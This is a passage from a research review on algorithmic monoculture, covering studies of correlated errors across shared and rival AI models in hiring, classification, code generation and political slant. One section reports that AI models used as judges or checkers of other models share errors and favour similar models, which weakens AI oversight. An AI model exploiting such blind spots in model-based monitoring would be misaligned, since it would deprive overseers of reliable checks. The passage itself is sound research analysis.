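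### Shared data and shared models

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured harm to the firms, while Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Their homogenization measure divides the number of joint failures by the number expected if failures were independent, so a value of 1 means there were no more joint failures than expected.

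The first experiment varied the training data. One set of models made two predictions about people in a German credit dataset, and another made three predictions about people in American census data. The models in each set learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people, drawn at random from the same source. Error rates were almost the same either way, but homogenization was generally higher when the models shared records. Testing the models one at a time would not have revealed this difference. Comparing racial groups would also have hidden much of it, because homogenization was close to 1 for groups but clearly higher for individuals.

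The results for foundation models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some added a small classifier to the unchanged image model CLIP, some fine-tuned CLIP, and some used no foundation model. The systems with no foundation model failed together most, followed by those using unchanged CLIP and then those using fine-tuned CLIP. If sharing a foundation model makes systems fail together, the systems without one should have done so least. They may have picked up the same quirks because they had learned only from the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had also learned from a much larger collection. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of sharing and included no independent systems.

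In tests on text, systems that used the language model RoBERTa unchanged again failed together more often than systems that fine-tuned it. But changing only 0.08% of RoBERTa's weights led to about as many joint failures as fine-tuning all of them. The number of weights two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

CLIP and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards, and each task was a simple classification. Hospital assistants that send different prompts to the same unmodified model most resemble the systems that used CLIP or RoBERTa without fine-tuning, and those systems failed together more than the fine-tuned ones. A more direct test would compare many applications that do the same job, some built on one model and some on others, with varied prompts and retrieved documents. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test.

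### Commercial systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined records of how commercial systems from firms such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had performed on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022, with three competing systems on each dataset. The table shows five of the datasets. If the three systems failed independently, the share of cases on which all three fail would be the product of their error rates.

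| Task (dataset) | Error rates | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Sentiment of other reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
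| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

The three systems failed together more often than expected by chance on all 11 datasets. On many datasets, when the most accurate system was wrong, the other two were both wrong about half the time. Someone who switched to a competitor after a failure would often have experienced the same failure again.

Updates did little to reduce shared failures. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its improvement came on cases that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the improvement it could have made. After an update, Amazon's system correctly classified 78 WAIMAI reviews that all three systems had misclassified, but began to misclassify 78 others that both competitors already got wrong.

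These results don't show that shared models caused the failures. The companies reveal too little about their systems for Toups and colleagues to check what the systems have in common, and some cases may just be hard. All three systems were more likely to misread a face when human annotators disagreed about it, but they also misread some faces on which the annotators agreed. Difficulty alone could explain the overall pattern only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

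Toups and colleagues found that, on 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both right or both wrong more often, relative to chance, than two AI models were. Unlike the doctors, though, the models failed together disproportionately on dark skin. On the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. Replacing the doctors with those models might have reduced joint errors overall while concentrating the remaining ones on patients with dark skin.

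### One vendor and three million job applicants

The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened 3.4 million people for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's existing staff from other players, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. Employers were very likely to reject anyone the software did not recommend.

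Among people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people.

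Two employers sometimes used exactly the same model, but few applicants encountered the same model twice. More often, different models assessed an applicant on the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. Models that gave similar weight to those results would tend to reject the same person.

To see whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern, the study reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies made their decisions independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening.

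That comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, while the researchers had designed the fictitious ones to be about equally appealing. Even employers with no software in common would tend to reject the same weak applicants and accept the same strong ones, so more people would be rejected everywhere than expected by chance. The study had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so there is no way to tell from its data how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

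Its simulation gives better evidence on whether any applicant was unacceptable to every employer. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. If applicants chose among positions that attracted similar people, they would need to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

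### Language models that read résumés

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They had 20 models from five companies score 60 real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a mix of models, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model and the same job description, they would have interviewed the same applicants, and 75% would have had no interview.

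Using different models therefore greatly reduced exclusion, but it remained well above the level expected from independent choices. Part of the remaining 20% may be justified, because some résumés were a poor fit for the job. The 75% figure is an upper extreme, since real firms would add their own prompts and job descriptions, and the model's scores might vary between runs.

The results were different when Kim and colleagues simulated hiring instead of interviews. There were 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so half the applicants had to go without a job whichever models the firms used. With a single shared model, firms were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters thought best, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem suggests. But the applicants who got jobs were happier with them, because the same people got offers from many firms and could choose their favorite. A shared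 model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

### Is it worse to fail everywhere?

The homogenization measure treats one person's rejection by every system as a special harm. Toups and colleagues explain why with an example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those two people have no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, six people lose one offer each but still have two. Both cases involve six wrongful rejections, but the first is more harmful because having no offers is far worse than having two instead of three.

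This argument works when one success is enough and one person's success doesn't prevent another's, as in medical diagnosis. A patient whose first doctor misses a cancer can still recover if a second doctor finds it, and the second diagnosis takes nothing away from other patients. If both doctors use the same model, fewer patients may benefit from a second opinion. The argument is weaker when harms simply add up, as with small overcharges, though it may be less fair for one person to bear them all. And some people deserve rejection everywhere, such as a would-be lawyer who hasn't passed the bar exam.

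Hiring meets the first condition but often not the second. Suppose each company in the example has only two jobs. Six people will get jobs and four will not, whether the companies reject the same two candidates or different ones, so shared mistakes change only who is left out.

### The dispute over exclusion

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, argues that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may do a person little harm, because other employers will judge them differently. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, its arbitrary judgement can shut that person out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman thought this wrong even if the people excluded don't share a race, gender or similar group. In later work, Creel adds that people shut out in this way could reasonably object if a cheap alternative existed, and proposes that firms add some randomness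 to their screening.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm makes exclusion more likely. They point out that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the first firm's preferred candidate is no longer available. With three candidates and two jobs, a shared ranking has six possible orders, and each candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. Two separate rankings have 36 combinations, and each candidate gets no job in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, a candidate's chance of getting no job is one in three either way.

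Hedden and Raghavan also argue that separate algorithms can exclude a whole group even if they aren't all biased against it. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm's first choice is someone different, so a group can be excluded without any algorithm ranking its members at the bottom. Whether separate algorithms are riskier than a shared one depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and Hedden and Raghavan think none of the assumptions they consider is obviously the most realistic.

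Hedden and Raghavan's argument is strong for jobs, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so it doesn't apply to diagnosis, speech recognition or other services where a correct result for one person doesn't prevent a correct result for another. They also set aside who gets past the first screening, because they think an interview is often of little value without a job at the end. On that view, the 4% figure from pymetrics may be weak evidence about unemployment.

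A shared system can also make discrimination easier to find. When the hiring study pooled all of pymetrics's decisions, the software's selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants. That gap met the usual American guideline, under which a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But when the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell short of the guideline for Black applicants. The researchers could check this many positions because one vendor held the records of 156 employers.

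The pymetrics data support Creel and Hellman more strongly on how long exclusion lasts. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm need not reject the same people year after year, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They add that separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice, B gets neither job, and the same happens if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. But pymetrics scored people only on their games, and applicants could not replay them for 330 days. Someone who played badly in January would take the same results to every employer that used the software until late November, whatever they had learned in the meantime.

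## Does choosing a different company's model give independent errors?

Choosing another company's model usually makes errors somewhat less alike, but it doesn't make them independent. In several tests of leading models in 2026, models from rival companies shared errors almost as often as models from the same company. A doctor who checks one assistant against another built on a rival's model therefore gets a weaker check than they might expect from two different brands. American viewers had a similar problem with election calls when the TV networks' separate decision desks all relied on one pool of data.

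Researchers disagree about how to interpret this overlap, because two models can choose the same wrong answer for reasons unrelated to how their developers made them.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues, who ran the résumé simulations described earlier, also compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They used two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option, so agreement on right answers didn't count as dependence.

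| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The baselines differ because the Helm questions have three wrong options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than they would by choosing at random.

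The résumé scores seem to show the same thing. Where a human rating was available, Kim and colleagues measured how far each model's score was from it. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these gaps had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because if the human rater was too harsh on an applicant, all the models would look too generous.

Kim and colleagues then tested which features of a pair of models predicted agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and in the résumé test it had no statistically significant effect.

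More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, especially on Helm. There, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer in about 60% of the cases where both erred. The predicted figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Two of the best models on Helm, even from different companies, would therefore agree on more of their joint errors than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 percentage points, less than sharing a developer did.

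Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging as they improve, but their data can't show why. They also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so better models may tend to choose those answers when they err. A weak model that is guessing will scatter its errors across the options, while a strong model can rule out the implausible ones, so its errors will often be the most plausible wrong answer. Improvement alone could therefore make errors more alike, even between models with no data or methods in common.

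The agreement between one pair of models is harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity, called CAPA, that removes this effect. It is a form of chance-corrected agreement:

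score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would choose the same option if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and would share a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3%, for a total of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 86% of questions, their score is (0.86 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.25. Two models that are each right half the time would agree by chance on only 33% of questions, so the same 86% agreement would give them a score of 0.79.

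(The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Two models that are almost evenly torn between A and B then count as similar even if one ends up choosing A and the other B.)

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had higher similarity scores on both sets of questions. This supports what Kim and colleagues found with a different measure, although the two studies used overlapping data.

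The similarity also affects how models grade each other. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were correct. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

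Excluding models from the judge's own family wouldn't remove this bias, because judges also favoured similar models from other companies. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem and explained how it arises. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also marks a right answer as wrong if it would have got the question wrong, so it underrates more accurate models.

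### Leading models in 2026

Most of the models in those two studies are now old. The newest proprietary models with published results on shared errors seem to be GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested as judges. Each model chose the better response in each of 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

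The same study tested three of Google's Gemini models, so pairs from one company can be compared with pairs from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) made a similar comparison with 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how 15 open models from five families judged whether claims were true. It used two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

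| Study | Task | Error correlation, same company or family | Error correlation, different companies or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better response | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Hard multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging claims, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging claims, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

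The tasks and models differ between rows, so the rows shouldn't be ranked against each other. But changing company or family lowered the correlation by at most 0.1 in every row, and in one row it didn't lower it at all.

Even a real reduction in correlation may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. With the first probe, pairing models from different families reduced this from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With the second, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They explain this with the formula for joint errors, here extended to two systems with different error rates:

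joint errors = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose a model and its checker each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. An equally accurate checker from another family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. A checker from the same family that accepts only 15% of false claims reduces it slightly more, to 8.1%, with the correlation still at 0.36. A buyer who picks a less accurate model because it comes from another company could easily end up worse off.

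The trade-off is more extreme in the judge study. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. On average, the leading models were wrong on 11% of pairs and the small ones on 34%. By the same formula, a second leading model from another company would repeat about 48% of the first one's mistakes and a small open model about 43%, so the small model would catch slightly more of them. But it would also wrongly dispute the first model's answer on about 29% of all pairs, compared with 6% for the second leading model. A doctor who got false alarms on more than a quarter of questions would probably stop paying attention to them.

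Some evidence points the other way, with stronger models being more independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far several models' answers deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. With only 62 tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, which overlaps with some of the figures in the table.

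### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Multiple-choice tests offer few wrong answers, which could make models look more alike than they are. A computer program can fail in many ways, which researchers can check by running it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 inputs per problem. For pairs of programs written for the same problem, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed.

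Nogueira and colleagues found that errors in programs from different models overlapped less than errors in programs from the same model, but still far more than they would by chance. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when they asked for unconventional solutions. Changing the programming language reduced the overlap a little.

The overlap in failures limited the improvement from having several programs vote on each output. With programs from different models, voting among three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, whose programs passed every test 98% of the time.

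Unlike the leaderboard studies, this study found that stronger models' failures were more distinctive. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid simple mistakes that weak models share. For example, on one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. Most of the twelve models were small or older, so the result may not hold among today's leading models.

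Counting shared test failures can also miss shared mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues read the code of 34 partly correct programs for one problem and found that most had taken the same wrong shortcut, even though the programs failed in 16 different patterns. The task was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, but these programs used totals such as the grid's size instead of the layout.

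Human programmers also make correlated errors. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, largely because of mistakes in a few geometric calculations.

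In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI coding agents, models that write and test software with little supervision. They gave the 1986 specification to agents from several companies and got 48 programs good enough to test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

Using a different company's agent helped only slightly. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs written by the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents (55%). These percentages leave out the 27 programs that never failed, including all those written by OpenAI's agent. A buyer could therefore have avoided the shared failures by choosing the right agent, but choosing two different agents would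 not have guaranteed this.

Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. The agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Another group of failures came from the specification's ambiguous description of angles.

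### Why would rivals' models make the same mistakes?

Overlapping training data is the most obvious candidate explanation for shared errors. Companies keep their datasets secret, but they all draw on public text and code. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that buying from another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's ancestry, but usually not the public data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities and that the models made broadly the same errors. This is consistent with the models having learned those errors from the same code, but doesn't prove it.

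Models can also share an ancestor through fine-tuning or distillation. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce this problem, and still found that similarity rose with accuracy. However, models from different developers can also have a common ancestor.

Similar training methods are a weaker candidate. Goel and colleagues found a steeper rise in similarity among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this stage makes models more alike. But when *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gave three small models the same extra training on human preferences, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. That training lasted only 100 steps, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training that commercial models receive. Goel and colleagues also included models based on Mamba, an alternative to the standard architecture,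 and concluded that switching to it might not be enough to make a model's errors very different.

Finally, as with the twenty medical applications, some questions may be hard for every system. Ghanem cites a model of this that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 35%. Two unrelated systems would both be wrong on 0.05² = 0.25% of the easy questions and 0.35² = 12.25% of the hard ones, which averages 6.25%. Each system is wrong on 20% of questions overall, so if every question were equally hard, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which is 2.25 points lower.

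The missile program seems to be partly such a case, since programmers in 1986 also got the geometry wrong, and their errors couldn't have come from a language model's training data. But difficulty that affects all models equally can't explain why some pairs of models fail together more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated how similarly 38 models produce text, using only patterns in their outputs. Models that wrote in similar ways tended to fail together on ten benchmarks, even after the analysis accounted for their capability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. These differences between pairs suggest that shared failures also depend on the models themselves.

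### How much agreement is coincidence?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, is the most serious challenge to this research. Garg also worked on the Kim study, and Raghavan on the hiring theorem described earlier. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect, and that reasonable researchers can decide this differently.

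Kim and colleagues' result for Helm shows how much depends on it. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If the three wrong options are equally tempting, two independent models would match on 33% of their joint errors. Applying the chance correction to these errors gives

(0.60 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.40

Now suppose one wrong option is a good decoy that attracts 70% of all errors, while the other two attract 15% each. Independent models would then match on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of their joint errors, and the corrected score falls to

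(0.60 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.14

About two-thirds of the apparent dependence has gone, even though the models' answers haven't changed. If the decoy accounted for about 75% of errors, no apparent dependence would remain.

Jo and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item, and predicts how often the model gets the item right:

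probability of a right response = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The study treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. It then checked whether models still agreed more than these probabilities implied.

On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, the correlations also shrank, but models still formed clusters, which matched their developers and families better than they matched accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models share some errors because of where they came from.

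Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the Helm models are independent, because their method can miss flaws that all the models share. It estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so if a shared flaw makes every model miss a question, the method treats the question as hard and finds no dependence. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which are likely to share data and methods, the correlations looked like random noise. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's models began to show.

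Jo and colleagues got the same result in a test where they knew the models were alike. They trained 40 random forests, a type of statistical model, to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed independent until the researchers added other types of model to the analysis. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when all the available models share them. The researchers also prove that any pattern of agreement can count as coincidence if the definition of coincidence is flexible enough.

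When models choose the same tempting wrong answer, it isn't clear whether their agreement should count as coincidence. The question is probably just tricky if people choose that answer too, but if only language models do, its appeal may come from their shared training. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer to one problem more than 99% of the time, and still strongly preferred it when shown only the answer options, so the preference didn't depend on the question. Comparing models' errors with people's errors on the same questions would help separate the two explanations, but the leaderboards don't record human answers.

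Some apparent shared errors come from faulty test questions. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. This matters more as models improve, because faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Suppose two judges are each marked wrong on 8% of questions. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions and both judges answer those correctly, their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.23, even if the judges are otherwise independent.

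Two findings suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* adjusted for difficulty, and the average correlation between leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467 on one set of questions and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But that study measured difficulty by how often small open models failed, so the adjustment could have missed other questions that are hard for the leading models.

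### Failing together still matters

For someone relying on a second model, the dispute about what causes shared errors matters less than it might seem. If two assistants give a doctor the same wrong dose, the patient is harmed whether the models learned it from the same website or the question was confusing. Correcting the score from 0.40 to 0.14 doesn't make the doctor more likely to notice the mistake. To know how far to trust the second assistant, the doctor needs to know how often it is wrong when the first one is, which neither score measures.

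What to do about a shared error depends on its cause. If two models share a flaw because of their training data, a model trained on other data might catch it. If the question is ambiguous or very hard, another model will probably fail too, so the doctor needs a different kind of check, such as a published dosing table.

Adding models from more companies also has limits. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2.3%, so an estimate based on them would have been too low. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

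## Do shared models spread the same framings and opinions?

Models from different companies often take similar positions on political issues, and controlled experiments show that a slanted assistant can change what people write and think. In those experiments, though, the researchers usually chose the slant. Djourelova showed that one phrase in AP's copy moved readers' opinions, but it is unclear whether anyone has shown the same for a popular model's ordinary slant.

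A framing spreads through shared models only if the models' outputs favour or stress the same things and people or institutions then adopt those preferences.

### How alike are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind*, which also tested the reworded prompts described earlier, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, none with a single right answer. The researchers gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper covers in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then compared the answers using cosine similarity, with each answer represented by numbers that capture its meaning rather than by word counts.

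When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Different models sometimes used the same wording too. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

It's hard to tell whether these scores are high, because any two sensible answers to the same request will have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models and sorted them by idea in two ways.

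| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | almost none | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt and model, any ideas (*Artificial Hivemind*) | not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row compares each model's answers with one another, under settings meant to increase variety. These pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the convergence is real. But the averages between different models start at 0.71, which is about what two answers with different ideas would score. Similarity scores are therefore stronger evidence that each model repeats itself than that rival companies' models share ideas.

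Sorting the answers by content gives clearer evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, as did 90.2% of the answers from the 43 original models. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without knowing how often people would choose a river, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that most came from language models.

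Prompts that ask for originality can make the answers somewhat more varied, though simply paraphrasing the prompt made little difference in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for originality in several ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under their strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

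### Which side do the models take?

Political slant matters more here than a river metaphor, which does little harm. Earlier researchers often measured slant with multiple-choice questionnaires, which few people give to models in real life. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real requests for help with writing, and combined them into about 2.5 million prompts. They used 1,000 of the templates in their tests and had another model classify each answer as entirely or mostly for the issue, neutral, or mostly or entirely against it.

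Each of the eight models, all current in November 2024, took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had a usual stance on 180 issues. It was neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and took a side on 111. Some of those positions were uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

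To compare models, Röttger and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models take each stance equally often and 1 if they never take the same one. The average divergence across all issues was at most 0.02 for every pair of models, so their stances were very similar, though not identical. Two models would differ by about 0.02 if one wrote favourably 60% of the time, neutrally 30% and unfavourably 10%, and the other did so 45%, 35% and 20% of the time.

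The clearest exceptions concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen usually wrote favourably about China's political system, and it was often neutral about Chinese internet restrictions, which the other models criticised. Using a model from a company in another country therefore changed the slant on that country's politics but made little difference on most other issues.

On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could also compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. They scored both from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour. On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 from those of Democratic voters and 0.8 from those of Republican voters. The website's users are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics, but all the models were closer to the Democratic voters.

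Newer studies mostly agree, except about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play conversations and scored them from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that this was not distinguishable from zero. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 propositions from the 2026 Swedish election campaign. The average correlation with the other models' positions was 0.82 for both Claude and Gemini, 0.77 for GPT and 0.63 for Grok. Grok leaned against introducing a third legal gender, while the other five, on average, leaned in favour. Part of GPT's difference from the other models came from answering neutrally more often, rather than from taking the opposite side.

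A user who wants another political perspective can therefore get one from some rival models. That may be easier than finding a model with independent factual errors, since a company can choose a model's political tone more directly than its factual mistakes.

### How far the slant depends on the question

Instructions can change a model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini usually complied on 79% of issues when Röttger and colleagues asked for text in favour, and on 93% when they asked for text against. But it often added an unrequested point for the other side, and the more strongly it favoured a position by default, the harder it was to make it argue the opposite. People who state no view will therefore get the default, and some who state one will get a diluted version of it.

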